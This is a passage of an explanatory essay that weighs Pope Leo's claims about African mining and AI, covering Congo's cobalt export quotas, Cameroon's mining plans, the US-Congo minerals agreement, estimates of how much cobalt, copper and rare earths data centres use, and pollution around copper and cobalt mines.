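Some in the Church speak more hopefully about natural resources than Leo did in Africa. One is Ghanaian Cardinal Peter Turkson, now chancellor of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, who discussed large-scale mining at the Zambian conference in 2016. On 3 September 2026, he attended the launch of a 1.5-megawatt solar project at Veritas University in Abuja, Nigeria. He said the Church should recognise natural resources as gifts from God and use appropriate technology to transform them for people's benefit, according to Catholic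 World Report's *Catholic cardinal highlights technology’s role in transforming Africa’s resources* (2026).

Turkson was talking about solar electricity, which he compared with diesel generators, and he did not endorse mining. He and Leo both start from the belief that God meant resources for everyone, but they differ in emphasis. In Africa Leo mostly described resources as things that powerful people take, while Turkson described them as things that people can put to work. Turkson's view could also extend to a well-run copper refinery, and the solar panels he came to celebrate contain mined silver and copper.

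### Why governments want to process at home

Workers crush cobalt ore and separate out much of the waste rock, which leaves a concentrate. Chemical treatment turns the concentrate into an intermediate product such as cobalt hydroxide, which a refinery makes into metal or battery chemicals. Each stage adds to the price, so a country that exports cobalt at an early stage forgoes the profits, wages and taxes from the later ones. African governments that want more processing at home are objecting to the "subordinate roles" that Leo criticises in his encyclical.

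Congo has gone furthest towards requiring local processing. On 29 June 2026 its ministers of mines, foreign trade and the economy signed an order banning the export of copper and cobalt concentrates, Reuters reported in *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says* (2026). Congo already exports most of its cobalt as hydroxide, so the order probably matters more for copper. It also leaves the final refining stage abroad.

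Processing needs a lot of electricity, and Congo is short of it. The government is counting on Inga 3, a planned dam on the Congo River, but has not finished the studies or raised the money to build it. A ban on exporting concentrate can take effect long before a new dam supplies power to a smelter, and in the meantime a mine without access to a local plant may have to store its concentrate or cut production.

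Local processing can also harm the environment, which its supporters mention less often. Harris warned that processing rare earths can be extremely dirty because it uses large amounts of chemicals that can contaminate water unless regulators watch closely. A country that insists on processing its own minerals takes on that risk along with the jobs. By Leo's test of who bears the burdens, people living near a badly run refinery would have as strong a complaint as those near a badly run mine.

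### Congo's cobalt quotas

Congo has tried to increase its income from minerals by selling less cobalt. On 22 February 2025, with the price at a nine-year low of around $10 a pound, ARECOMS, the regulator of the country's strategic minerals market, suspended all cobalt exports. *Temporary suspension of cobalt export from the Democratic Republic of Congo*, a policy summary by the International Energy Agency, attributes the suspension to high stocks on the market. The suspension was to last four months, but ARECOMS extended it twice and then replaced it with quotas.

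| Period | Rule | Cobalt allowed out |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February to 15 October 2025 | Full suspension | None |
| 16 October to 31 December 2025 | Monthly quotas | 18,125 tonnes |
| 2026, as first planned | Annual quota | 96,600 tonnes |
| 2027, as first planned | Annual quota, open to quarterly adjustment | 96,600 tonnes |
| From 30 November 2026 | Second full suspension | None until further notice |

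The annual quota has two parts. According to IEA's *DRC ARECOMS Decision No. 004/2025*, exporters share a base quota of 87,000 tonnes in proportion to their past exports, with an exception for a state-owned cobalt company. ARECOMS controls the other 9,600 tonnes and can use them for projects it considers nationally important. According to Reuters' *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026), the regulator decided in June 2026 that companies would forfeit any first-half allowance they had not used by the end of the month, and that it would add the forfeited amount to its own share.

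Before cobalt leaves Congo, inspectors physically check the shipment and the exporter collects certificates from several agencies. *Congo sets new export conditions to keep tight grip on cobalt* reported in December 2025, when the rules took effect, that the exporter must also pay a 10% royalty in advance, within 48 hours of declaring the metal's origin and sale. Customs will not clear the shipment without a receipt. This makes it harder for a company to export first and argue about the royalty later, but each extra certificate also gives an official a chance to ask for a bribe.

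The price of cobalt hydroxide delivered to China rose by 69.9% between 21 September, when Congo announced the quotas, and 9 December, according to S&P Global. Traders had expected the quotas to bring the market towards balance without an immediate spike, according to Argus Media's *DRC cobalt quotas to address structural surplus* (2025). Cobalt traded at around $24 a pound that December, up from $16 in August, Creamer Media (2025) reported. Many buyers had received almost nothing from Congo since the middle of the year.

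MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg, reported that the price of cobalt hydroxide more than quadrupled, peaked in April 2026 and then fell by almost half. Congo shipped 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, compared with more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024. Nine months of quota would have allowed 72,450 tonnes. The price therefore fell while Congo was exporting less than its limit, which suggests that weak demand, existing stocks and recycled metal caused the fall.

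By a rough calculation, with tonnage down by more than half, the price had to be about 2.4 times its 2024 level for Congo's cobalt to earn as much as before. The price was probably well above that around the April peak. By late November, cobalt hydroxide cost only a little over twice its low, so each month's exports, and the 10% royalty on them, were probably worth about the same as in 2024 or somewhat less. Companies still own the cobalt they could not export, and the state can collect royalties on it later if the price holds up. The policy may have paid for itself, but it has not made Congo far richer.

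The quotas also did little to change who sells the cobalt. Because they are based on past exports, the largest went to the Chinese company CMOC, Swiss-based Glencore and Eurasian Resources Group. The suspensions cover artisanal cobalt too, and artisanal miners are in a weaker position because they usually need to sell within days, while a large company can store metal and wait for a better price. Congo launched its first batch of traceable artisanal cobalt in November 2025, which could eventually give some of these miners a more secure market.

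ARECOMS stopped exports again on 30 November 2026. It blamed slower consumption, rising inventories and "speculative practices in the market", and said it would review the ban after four months and use the pause to adjust the quotas. ABC News' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for batteries* (2026) put Congo's share of world supply at roughly 75%, so a decision in Kinshasa can change cobalt prices worldwide. But the ban may help Indonesia, the second-largest producer, and buyers who find another supplier or switch to cobalt-free batteries may not return to Congolese cobalt.

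Congo's government has real power over the market and uses it, which complicates the view that outsiders simply take what they want from African countries. But the quotas govern tonnage and royalties, and higher prices do not require mines to clean up their waste or ministries to build schools nearby.

### What Cameroon mines

Cameroon, where Leo gave his speech, has so far been a much smaller mining country. In *Cameroun : le pari de l’industrialisation minière*, the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, lists deposits including iron, bauxite, gold, cobalt, nickel and manganese. But artisanal and small-scale miners, most of them digging for gold, have dominated the industry, and mining makes up only a small percentage of the economy. Most of the state's income from underground resources has come from oil and gas.

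The government says this is changing. Fuh Calistus Gentry, the interim mines minister, said on 27 November 2026 that five large projects had entered production in 2025. Cameroon Tribune's *Mining Reforms* (2026) lists them as the iron ore mines at Bipindi Grand-Zambi and Kribi-Lobé, the Minim-Martap bauxite mine, a marble quarry at Bidzar and the Colomine gold mine. Three more iron ore projects and two gold projects are due in 2026 and 2027. The minister may have overstated progress, because in July the government's spokesman, René Emmanuel Sadi, had described the same five projects only as launched.

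None of these projects produces rare earths or cobalt. Fuh placed rare earths and other critical minerals in the medium term, after the iron and gold. Cameroun24's *Terres rares à Minta Est* reported in September that Lion Rock Minerals had found concentrations of up to 21.15% rare-earth oxides at Minta Est. That concentration is very high, but the richest sample shows little about a deposit's average grade or whether anyone can mine it at a profit. The pursuit of rare earths that Leo described to students in Yaoundé is therefore something Cameroon's government still hopes to attract.

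In Cameroon Tribune's *The National Mining Sector Is An Undeniably Powerful Lever*, Sadi said the aim was to make Cameroon "the leading country in Africa" in exploiting these minerals, which he linked to clean energy and not to AI. In words close to those Leo might have used, he also promised that the country's underground wealth would benefit Cameroonians "first and foremost", with due regard for the environment and future generations.

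Cameroon's government wants to process the country's most abundant minerals locally, turning iron ore into steel, bauxite into aluminium, limestone into cement, and clay and feldspar into tiles. It expects to power the processing plants with gas, hydropower and solar energy, and is considering nuclear power in the long term.

Official expectations for mining revenue vary considerably. Ncube (2026), in *Cameroon Bets $3.1 Billion on Iron Ore to Outrun Oil Decline*, reported expected revenue of $1.75 billion, enough to overtake oil. According to Cameroon Tribune's *Sustainable Mineral Transformation*, the five projects and a reform of the gold trade are expected to yield more than 2,000 billion CFA francs (about €3 billion) a year. The two figures may measure different things, such as sales and state income, and both are forecasts for an industry that has barely started.

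The gold reform relates most closely to Leo's complaint about how officials manage wealth. A state company, SONAMINES, now has the sole right to verify the gold mines' output and to buy and market gold for the state. It also collects the state's share at the site. Fuh said inspectors had identified more than 200 unauthorised mining companies, and that the authorities had prosecuted 137 over unpaid fines and revoked 74 exploration permits. If those numbers are right, a large part of Cameroon's gold mining had been operating illegally while the government neglected it.

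### Washington's argument for new supplies

The United States wants more mines in Africa for a different reason, which is that American officials want mines and refineries China does not control. China has more than half of the world's known reserves of rare earths and is Congo's main partner in minerals. A country that depends on one supplier for its magnets or batteries could lose them in a trade dispute or a war, and that risk looked real after China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025. European governments have similar worries, which is partly why Goldfajn was looking for investors in Rome.

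If American and Chinese companies compete for the same deposit, the producing country's government can ask for a better price, more local processing or a new railway. Trump made a broader promise when he announced agreements with Congo and Rwanda, saying they would "provide economic benefits for everybody" (Mongabay, 2026).

The DRC and the United States signed their *Strategic Partnership Agreement* in Washington on 4 December 2025. Its preamble describes the American interest as secure supply chains for industries such as defence, energy, advanced technologies and cars. It does not name AI there, though "advanced technologies" would cover it. The Congolese interests listed include new partners, jobs, processing inside the country and state authority over its territory.

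The main mechanism is the Strategic Asset Reserve, a list of mineral deposits and exploration areas that Congo selects. When a project on the list opens, US investors have three months to make a proposal and up to six months to negotiate. Congo may turn to investors from other approved countries and qualifying Congolese investors only after that. A successful proposal must show how it will help supply the US market. Congo makes the final choice, but if the two governments disagree about whether an investor is eligible, Congo cannot sign until a joint committee decides by consensus. This could let the US hold up a Chinese bid for a long time.

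The agreement aims for better labour standards, more local processing and legal, traceable artisanal mining. But some of its commitments are firmer than others. Congo "shall" grant first offers and notify Washington of any change to its cobalt quotas, though it keeps the right to set them. On artisanal mining, both sides only "endeavor" to act, and under another clause, nothing in the agreement commits either government to spend money. Congo also promised investors in qualifying projects a ten-year guarantee of stable taxes, which they can renew. That may attract capital, but it would make it harder for a later government to ask for a larger share.

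Critics in the United States have criticized this imbalance. The campaign group Public Citizen calls such deals "overreaching" and says Congo loses control over its minerals under this one. On 17 August 2026, 54 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the administration about its mineral deals. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that they feared the deals could undermine human rights, environmental protection and local development, and that they asked for binding guarantees. In an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Christian-Géraud Neema (2026) raised a political risk, arguing that Congo's president, Félix Tshisekedi, was drawing Washington into his pursuit of a third term.

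After almost a year the results are modest. Patient Ligodi of Radio France Internationale reviewed them in November in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). The most tangible was a trial delivery of 12,000 tonnes of Congolese copper to the American stockpile of critical minerals. Gécamines, Congo's state mining company, had said in January that it would buy 100,000 tonnes of the year's copper from the Tenke Fungurume mine for the US market. Some of the metal meant to reduce American dependence on China therefore comes from a mine run by a Chinese company, CMOC.

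Congo named its first list of deposits in February, a month late, and passed the promised tax law in August, ahead of time. It also signed a contract with the Portuguese builder Mota-Engil for its part of the railway to the Angolan port of Lobito, but doesn't expect the first results of the repair studies until March 2027. The two governments welcomed the progress when they met in Paris on 5 November, but gave no figures in their statement for money invested in Congo or jobs created. Those figures would show whether the partnership is helping Congolese people, and they may still be very small.

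### Where the two sides part

Each side accepts part of the other's case. Goldfajn implicitly acknowledged serious past mistakes when he promised to avoid repeating them. Cameroon's ministers describe illegal gold mining as a cause for concern, and better labour standards in Congo are still a goal of the American agreement. On the Church's side, neither Cardinal Baggio nor Leo rejects mining outright. Nearly all of them agree that current mining practices often fail local people.

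The two sides disagree partly about facts. Leo ties the damage to the digital economy, but the cobalt market that Congo's regulator watches depends mainly on batteries, so it matters how much of the mining serves AI. Goldfajn and the African governments believe that well-regulated mines can leave nearby communities healthier and richer, while Leo's speeches give little reason to expect this. Leo also says that mineral wealth often drives armed conflict, whereas the American agreement is based on the assumption that investment in the same minerals will help bring peace. Where the money disappears, it is still unsettled how much of the blame belongs to foreign companies and how much to the officials who deal with them.

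## How much of the mining serves AI

Data centres use between 0.2% and 2% of the cobalt that mines produce, by a rough calculation. AFP reported, in a dispatch that Channels TV carried, that the AI boom is "largely reliant" on cobalt for its data servers, but the available figures do not support this. Leo's own statement is better supported, because he spoke of the digital revolution and of raw materials in general, and portable electronics such as phones and laptops use about a third of all cobalt.

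AFP's sentence could mean either that AI companies cannot do without cobalt or that AI is the reason for much of the cobalt mining. The first could be true without the second, since a chipmaker may have no good substitute for a film of cobalt a few nanometres thick but buy too little to keep a mine open. AI would be a major cause of the damage around Congo's mines only if it were the reason for much of the mining.

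### The metals in a data centre

A data centre is a building that houses servers, which are computers stacked in racks, and the equipment that powers and cools them. Most of the metals in the public debate are used somewhere in a data centre.

| Part | Metals | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Silicon, copper, traces of cobalt | Silicon forms the chip, copper carries current inside it, and thin cobalt films protect some of the copper |
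| Circuit boards | Copper, tin, a little gold and silver | Copper tracks link the components and tin solder holds them in place |
| Heat sinks | Copper | Draw heat away from the processor |
| Capacitors | Tantalum in some, barium and titanium in others | Store small charges and keep the voltage steady |
| Hard disks | Neodymium and praseodymium (rare earths), a thin layer of cobalt alloy | Magnets move the arm that reads the disk, and the alloy holds the data |
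| Fans and pumps | Neodymium, sometimes dysprosium (rare earths) | Magnets turn some of the motors |
| Fibre-optic links | Germanium, gallium, indium, erbium (a rare earth) | Produce, carry and amplify light signals |
| Power converters | Gallium in newer designs | Switch current with less waste |
| Backup batteries | Lead, or lithium with or without cobalt | Supply power when the grid fails |
| Cables and transformers | Copper, aluminium | Bring electricity to the racks |
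| Gas turbines on site | Nickel and cobalt alloys | Withstand the heat of the burning gas |

Only the batteries and the turbines are likely to contain much cobalt. The batteries power the servers for a few minutes when the grid supply fails, until generators start, though AFP's wording suggests that they run the servers day to day. Many of these batteries contain no cobalt.

Writers on AI's environmental impact often list the metals without giving amounts. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, names Congolese cobalt, lithium, tantalum and rare earths as the key materials mined for AI hardware. The hardware does contain these materials, but a reader could easily take the list to mean that AI uses a lot of each.

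### One AI processor, taken apart

*From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) reports how much of each element is in a single Nvidia A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that does most AI calculation. The laboratory data came from *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the GPU's whole life cycle. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta all came to rely on it.

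The researchers separated the heat sink, the circuit board, the main chip and the current regulators. They ground up the parts, heated them to 500°C to burn off the plastic, and dissolved small samples in acid under pressure. No single acid dissolves everything, so they used three mixtures, including one for difficult elements such as silicon, tantalum and gallium. Then they heated the solution until each element gave off light at its own wavelengths, and calculated the amount of each element from the brightness of its light.

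Researchers found 32 elements in a unit weighing about 1.5 kg. Copper made up more than nine-tenths of the weight, at 1,374 grams, nearly all of it in the heat sink. The next largest amounts were iron (45.5 grams), tin (20.3), silicon (13.4) and nickel (11.1). The unit also held 0.55 grams of silver, 0.04 grams of gold and 16.5 milligrams of cobalt. The cobalt weighed less than a grain of rice and made up a smaller share of the unit's weight than it does of ordinary rock.

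The list contains no rare earths, gallium or tantalum. The absence of tantalum is a little surprising, because electronics makers use it in capacitors and the researchers had a procedure for finding it. The circuit board may explain this. It held 3.47 grams of barium and 1.21 grams of titanium, which are almost equal numbers of atoms, as in barium titanate, the usual material of ceramic capacitors. Nvidia's designers probably used ceramic capacitors where others might have used tantalum ones.

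Falk and colleagues also estimated the materials needed to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They assumed that training would wear out about 5,000 A100 GPUs, each lasting a year and running at 35% of its theoretical speed. That adds up to roughly 7 tonnes of what they class as toxic materials, almost all of it copper. The same GPUs contain about 83 grams of cobalt, or 16.5 milligrams each.

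The measurements cover one unit of one GPU model, and later GPUs may differ. They also leave out storage, networking, cooling and backup power, so the researchers call their totals lower bounds. The study shows that the processors themselves need hardly any cobalt or rare earths, but it can't establish how much a whole data centre contains, because the magnets and batteries are in the equipment it left out.

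Other work also points to copper. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) compared several sets of results and found the same pattern in the A100. The heat sink and circuit board account for nearly all the depletion of metal resources, while the chip and its memory account for most of the carbon footprint. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a standard server weighs 15.8 kg, mostly iron and iron alloys, and contains about 1 kg of copper. The eight A100s commonly used in one AI server contain a total of 11 kg of copper.

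### What data centres add to demand

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in its *Energy and AI* report that growth in data centres will require 512,000 tonnes of copper and 75,000 tonnes of silicon in 2030, each equal to 2% of total world demand in 2024. The equivalent shares are 3% for rare earths and 11% for gallium. *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, by The Oregon Group, which writes for investors, reports these IEA figures but lists none for cobalt or tantalum.

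These estimates cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and process bank payments. Falk and colleagues cite a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that AI will make up nearly 70% of demand for data-centre capacity by the end of the decade. If metal use followed the same proportion, AI's share would be about 2% for rare earths and 8% for gallium. But AI servers are denser and hotter than ordinary ones, so they may well need more copper and fewer hard disks.

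Fides published the IEA's percentages two days before the Vatican presented Leo's encyclical on AI. *Artificial Intelligence is not made only of bits* (Mainoldi, 2026) gives the copper figure as 512 tons, which is too low by a factor of a thousand. The article also lists cobalt and graphite among AI's raw materials, without quantities.

Data centres will probably affect the market for gallium more than for any other mineral, but African miners play little part in supplying it. Producers recover gallium mainly as a by-product of aluminium and zinc, and China does about 95% of the refining, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. A surge in demand for gallium would strain relations between the United States and China long before it had a noticeable effect in Congo.

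Copper matters much more to Africa. Congolese mines usually produce about ten tonnes of copper for each tonne of cobalt, so anyone who buys Congolese copper also helps pay for mining the cobalt. If data centres got a tenth of those 512,000 tonnes from Congo, the same ore would contain about 5,000 tonnes of cobalt at the usual ratio. Attributing all of that cobalt to AI would be double counting, since carmakers and others would buy it. But the copper could be a stronger link between AI and Congo's mines than any cobalt in the servers. The 2025 cobalt export ban showed how much copper matters, because mining continued almost as before while companies stored cobalt they could not sell.

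Data centres are still a small part of the growth in mining, much smaller than electrification. The *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (IEA, 2026) attributes about 75% of the growth in demand for key energy minerals in 2025 to the energy sector, meaning electric vehicles, batteries, power grids, and wind and solar power. Some of those grids and batteries serve data centres, so that share includes some demand from computing.

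### Who uses the cobalt

The most detailed recent figures come from an industry body, the Cobalt Institute. Its *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026), compiled by Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, puts world demand for cobalt in 2025 at 276,000 tonnes, 13% more than in 2024.

| Use | Tonnes, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | 113,000 | 41% |
| Portable electronics | 93,000 | 34% |
| Stationary batteries | 6,200 | 2% |
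| Superalloys, mainly for aircraft engines | 20,000 | 7% |
| Other industrial uses, such as cutting tools, catalysts and pigments | 36,000 | 13% |
| Remainder, mainly government stockpiling | 8,000 | 3% |

The cobalt demand figures do not list data centres separately. Their batteries are probably counted mostly as stationary batteries, a category that also covers batteries for power grids, factories and homes. Manufacturers of stationary batteries mainly use lithium iron phosphate, which contains no cobalt, so many more can be installed without adding much to cobalt demand. Armed forces used about 6,800 tonnes of cobalt in 2025, more than went into all stationary batteries, and 2,600 tonnes of that was for drones.

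About 21.3 million electric vehicles were sold in 2025, so each contained just over 5 kg of cobalt on average, counting the many with cobalt-free batteries. About 320,000 A100 processors would contain that 5 kg. The average is slightly too high because battery factories made more batteries than carmakers used that year, but correcting it would barely change the comparison.

AI also affects cobalt demand outside data centres. Demand from portable electronics rose by 15,000 tonnes in 2025. The Cobalt Institute attributes part of this growth to devices that run AI, which need larger batteries, and the rest to people replacing old phones and computers, but does not say how much each contributed. The institute also says AI data centres have increased demand for gas turbines, which contain cobalt superalloys.

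About half of the cobalt used in the United States goes into superalloys, chiefly for aircraft engines, according to Ewing (2026), in *Cobalt*, a chapter of the US Geological Survey's (USGS) annual review. China makes most of the world's batteries and is the largest consumer of refined cobalt. An American technology company may therefore buy almost no cobalt directly but still depend on it through Chinese-made batteries.

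### The cobalt calculation

Ewing put 2025 mine output at 310,000 tonnes, 73% of it from Congo. Nobody publishes the amount that ends up in data centres, so any estimate of it depends on assumptions.

Nvidia does not publish how many processors it ships. If factories made 20 million AI processors in a year, each with as much cobalt as the A100, those processors would contain 330 kg of cobalt in total. If the rest of each server held a hundred times as much cobalt as its processors, that would add 33 tonnes, or about 0.01% of world output.

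The remaining item is batteries. A low assumption is that data centres took a tenth of the cobalt in stationary batteries, and a high one is that they took all of it. The true share must be below the high figure because grid operators and households also buy these batteries.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| World mine output | 310,000 tonnes | 310,000 tonnes |
| Cobalt in stationary batteries | 6,200 tonnes | 6,200 tonnes |
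| Assumed share for data centres | 10% | 100% |
| Cobalt for data centres | 620 tonnes | 6,200 tonnes |
| Share of mine output | 0.2% | 2% |

The Cobalt Institute estimates mine output lower, at 270,000 tonnes, which would raise the high figure to 2.3%. A more serious problem is that analysts may count some of the small batteries inside server racks as portable electronics. Each 1% of that category that is actually server batteries would add 930 tonnes.

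Even under assumptions much more generous to AFP, AI would account for less than a tenth of the cobalt mined worldwide. Aircraft used about 11,500 of the 20,000 tonnes of cobalt in superalloys. If the other 8,500 tonnes all went into turbines for data centres, AI's total would reach 14,700 tonnes, or just under 5% of output. Attributing the whole increase in portable electronics to AI as well would bring the total to 29,700 tonnes, which is far more than AI could really have used.

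The other reading of AFP's sentence is not much better supported. Some chips and hard disks need a little cobalt, and engineers might struggle to replace it. But data centres can use cobalt-free batteries, and many already do. A severe shortage would hurt carmakers and phone makers long before it hurt the builders of data centres.

### Where rare earths come from

Rare earths have a stronger link to AI, since the IEA expects data centres to use a noticeable share of them, but only a weak link to African mining. *Rare Earths*, another USGS chapter (Johnston 2026), gives the weight of rare-earth oxides in the ore that each country mined in 2025.

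| Country | Tonnes, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 270,000 | 69% |
| United States | 51,000 | 13% |
| Australia | 29,000 | 7% |
| Myanmar | 22,000 | 6% |
| Thailand | 4,800 | 1% |
| Madagascar | 2,700 | 0.7% |
| Nigeria | 1,500 | 0.4% |
| All others | about 8,300 | 2% |
| World | 390,000 | 100% |

Madagascar and Nigeria, the only African countries for which Johnston recorded any production, together mined 4,200 tonnes, just over 1% of the total. Mainoldi also calls Burundi a producer, citing a 2015 article. If Burundi still mines any rare earths, the amount must be tiny, because all the countries not listed separately produced only 550 tonnes combined.

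These numbers are somewhat uncertain because USGS estimated output in Myanmar, Thailand and Madagascar from Chinese import records, which would omit ore sold elsewhere or smuggled into China. African output could be a little higher than 1%, but it would have to be many times higher to make Africa a major source.

Refining is even more concentrated, with China handling more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to the IEA. New plants in the United States and higher output in Malaysia have reduced China's share slightly since 2023. China's April 2025 export controls cover seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets withstand heat.

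Several Western countries are looking for new deposits in Africa. Mainoldi lists mining projects in Angola, Malawi, Namibia, Tanzania and Uganda, and deposits in South Africa, Kenya and Zambia. Cameroon has its early find at Minta Est. Johnston puts Tanzania's reserves at 890,000 tonnes and South Africa's at 860,000, but neither country mined any in 2025. Together they have a little over 2% of known world reserves, though Africa's total is likely to be higher because geologists have not measured many of its deposits to the same standard.

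A new African mine would also need a plant to process its ore. The IEA expects projects outside China, the leading producer, to add nearly 50,000 tonnes of mining capacity by 2035, but less than 40,000 tonnes of refining capacity and only about 18,000 tonnes of capacity to turn the metals into alloys and magnets. Unless companies build more plants outside China, some of the new ore will probably go there. African countries could then export rare earths on much the same terms as they have long exported copper.

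When Leo told students in Yaoundé that the pursuit of rare earths had brought devastation to Africa, he was describing something that had happened there only on a small scale. "Pursuit" might include exploration, and people can lose land to a project years before it produces anything. His sentence makes sense as a warning about what may come, but it describes the past much better for copper, cobalt and gold, which come under "raw materials", the other half of his phrase.

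### What the pope's defenders can reply

The digital revolution began decades before ChatGPT and includes every phone and laptop. Portable electronics used 93,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2025. Adding the high estimate for data centres brings the digital economy's share to about 36% of world cobalt demand. That share is large enough to justify what Leo said about raw materials. It also weakens any excuse technology companies might base on the small figure for data centres, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell phones, laptops or tablets as well as AI.

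In his encyclical, Leo goes further and ties mining to AI's own devices and microprocessors. The A100 measurements support that link if he meant copper and tin, but weaken it if he mainly meant cobalt or rare earths, which the processors contain in much smaller amounts. Neither copper nor tin comes mainly from Africa.

His defenders can also say that today's figures will soon be out of date. In the McKinsey forecast that Falk and colleagues cite, capacity for AI grows by a third every year from 2023 to 2030, which would multiply it more than sevenfold. This argument is good for copper and gallium but weak for cobalt. Cobalt Institute's *Biannual Cobalt Market report H1 2026* (2026) forecasts that demand will rise by 8% in 2026, with electric vehicles responsible for about 70% of the increase. The institute expects vehicles to use 220,000 tonnes a year by 2035, nearly twice as much as now,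 while use in portable electronics hardly grows. Use in stationary batteries would rise to about 9,000 tonnes. If these forecasts are right, the digital share of cobalt demand will shrink even as AI expands.

World production of rare earths grew from 64,500 tonnes in 1994 to 390,000 in 2025, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026). Most of that increase came before companies began building data centres for AI on today's scale, and demand for magnets used in motors, wind turbines and electronics contributed more to it than AI did.

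The reply that depends least on forecasts is the moral premise that buyers who profit from hidden harm share responsibility for it, even if they take only 1% of a mine's output. A share that small can also be a significant amount. The high estimate for data centres, 6,200 tonnes, is more cobalt than Congo's artisanal miners produced in 2024, though the two amounts are not the same cobalt. Those miners supplied less than 2% of the world total that year, yet their work has been at the centre of public concern about the metal for years.

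Larger buyers can achieve more. If every data centre switched to cobalt-free batteries, people living near the mines of southern Congo would probably notice no difference. Carmakers and phone makers could change much more by paying for better conditions or refusing to buy from the worst mines. A campaign that blames AI for the harms of cobalt mining may draw attention away from these companies.

The focus on AI may also hide a harder choice for the Church. The largest single use of cobalt is in electric vehicles, which help to replace oil, and Francis called in *Laudato Si'* for the world to give up fossil fuels without delay. Deciding how much mining is acceptable for the sake of a cleaner climate is more difficult for a Catholic than condemning mines that serve chatbots, and Leo did not raise that question in Yaoundé.

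## What mines do to the land, health and work around them

Copper and cobalt mining has polluted land and water in southern Congo and left large amounts of metal in the bodies of people who live nearby. To that extent, Leo's claim of environmental and social devastation is well supported. It is harder to establish how much illness the metals have caused, how many miners work under coercion, and whether the communities would be better off without the mines. Most of the African evidence concerns copper and cobalt, and very little concerns rare earths.

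### How copper and cobalt mines pollute

Copper and cobalt make up only a few per cent of the ore at most mines, so nearly everything a company digs up becomes waste. Workers pile up the rock that holds too little metal and crush the rest. After processing, they pump the fine, wet remains, known as tailings, into ponds behind dams. Any sulphide minerals in the waste react with air and rain to form sulphuric acid, which dissolves metals in the rock and carries them into streams and groundwater. Processing plants also use sulphuric acid to get copper and cobalt out of the ore, so their waste can be acidic even where the ore was not.

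Dust spreads the metals further. It comes from blasting, crushing, dried-out tailings and trucks on unpaved roads, and it settles on floors, food and toys. Artisanal miners add to the dust when they break ore by hand or store it at home. They also wash ore in rivers and ponds that other people use.

The metals also get into the food chain. *Beneath the Green* (2024), by RAID, a British group that investigates companies, summarises research that found high concentrations of them in water, plankton, reeds and fish in Congo's copper-cobalt belt. *Impacts of Trace Metals Pollution of Water, Food Crops, and Ambient Air* reports that residents of villages in Zambia and Congo said vegetation was dying and rivers and wells had turned cloudy. The study also found trace metals in every urine sample tested, but everyone's urine contains some, so this means little without knowing the amounts.

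Mines also take land that people farm or live on. *Blood Batteries* (Kara, 2025) used satellite images from 2009 to 2021 and found large losses of farmland and water bodies around Kolwezi, the main cobalt-mining city. Siddharth Kara, a University of Nottingham researcher, says that everyone living on land under a mining permit had to leave, probably hundreds of thousands of people, but he cites no count. One well-documented case is Kasulo, a neighbourhood of Kolwezi where more than 550 households lost their homes in 2017 after a Chinese-owned company acquired a concession there. In June 2026 the Congolese Jesuit Toussaint Kafarhire gave another example, a girls' secondary school in Haut-Katanga province with mining less than 50 metres away (*Balancing Development and Ecological Justice in the DRC*, Kafarhire, 2026).

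Pollution can last long after a mine closes. At Kabwe in Zambia, a lead and zinc mine closed in 1994 after almost 90 years. *Maternal blood lead levels and proximity to legacy mining contamination in Kabwe* reports that 43.7% of 510 pregnant women tested there had blood lead above the reference level of 3.5 micrograms per decilitre. The share was 84.4% in the worst-affected township and 8.8% in the least affected. Kabwe shows that closing a mine without cleaning it up leaves the next generation exposed, though the effects in Kolwezi may differ because lead is more poisonous than copper or cobalt.

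### The different damage from rare earths

Many rare-earth ores contain thorium or uranium. Refiners separate these out with strong chemicals, which leaves radioactive waste that needs safe storage for a very long time. Near Baotou in northern China, decades of processing have filled a huge pond with such waste.

In southern China and northern Myanmar, miners get rare earths out of clay by drilling holes into a hillside, pouring in a solution of ammonium sulphate, and collecting the liquid that seeps out lower down. This needs no large pit, but the chemicals can contaminate streams, and soaked slopes may collapse. As China tightened its rules, much of this work moved to Myanmar, where armed groups control many of the sites and nobody enforces environmental law. In 2025 Thai officials found too much arsenic in the Kok River, which flows down from Myanmar, and suspected that it came from rare-earth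 and gold mines upstream.

There is little comparable evidence from Africa because it mines so few rare earths. Mainoldi lists radioactive dust, toxic leaching chemicals and deforestation among the effects of mining for AI, but gives no measurements and names no African site. He quotes a Congolese archbishop who, speaking about Congo's minerals in general, called the damage there "immense and serious" and blamed mining that ignores the rules.

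### Spills and collapses in 2025 and 2026

On 18 February 2025 a tailings dam failed at a copper plant near Kitwe, in Zambia. The plant belongs to Sino-Metals Leach, a licensed industrial company and a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company. Acidic waste ran into a stream that feeds the Kafue, one of the country's most important rivers. It killed fish and crops and forced the authorities to shut off Kitwe's water supply. Officials first estimated the spill at 50 million litres, or roughly 50,000 tonnes. Drizit, a South African clean-up firm that Sino-Metals had hired, later put it at 1.5 million tonnes, about 30 times as much. Sino-Metals rejected that figure.

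In November 2025, waste water from a Congo Dongfang Mining plant flooded parts of Lubumbashi, Congo's second-largest city, and the government suspended the company's operations there for three months. Congo Dongfang, which belongs to the Chinese cobalt producer Huayou, also took over land in Kasulo.

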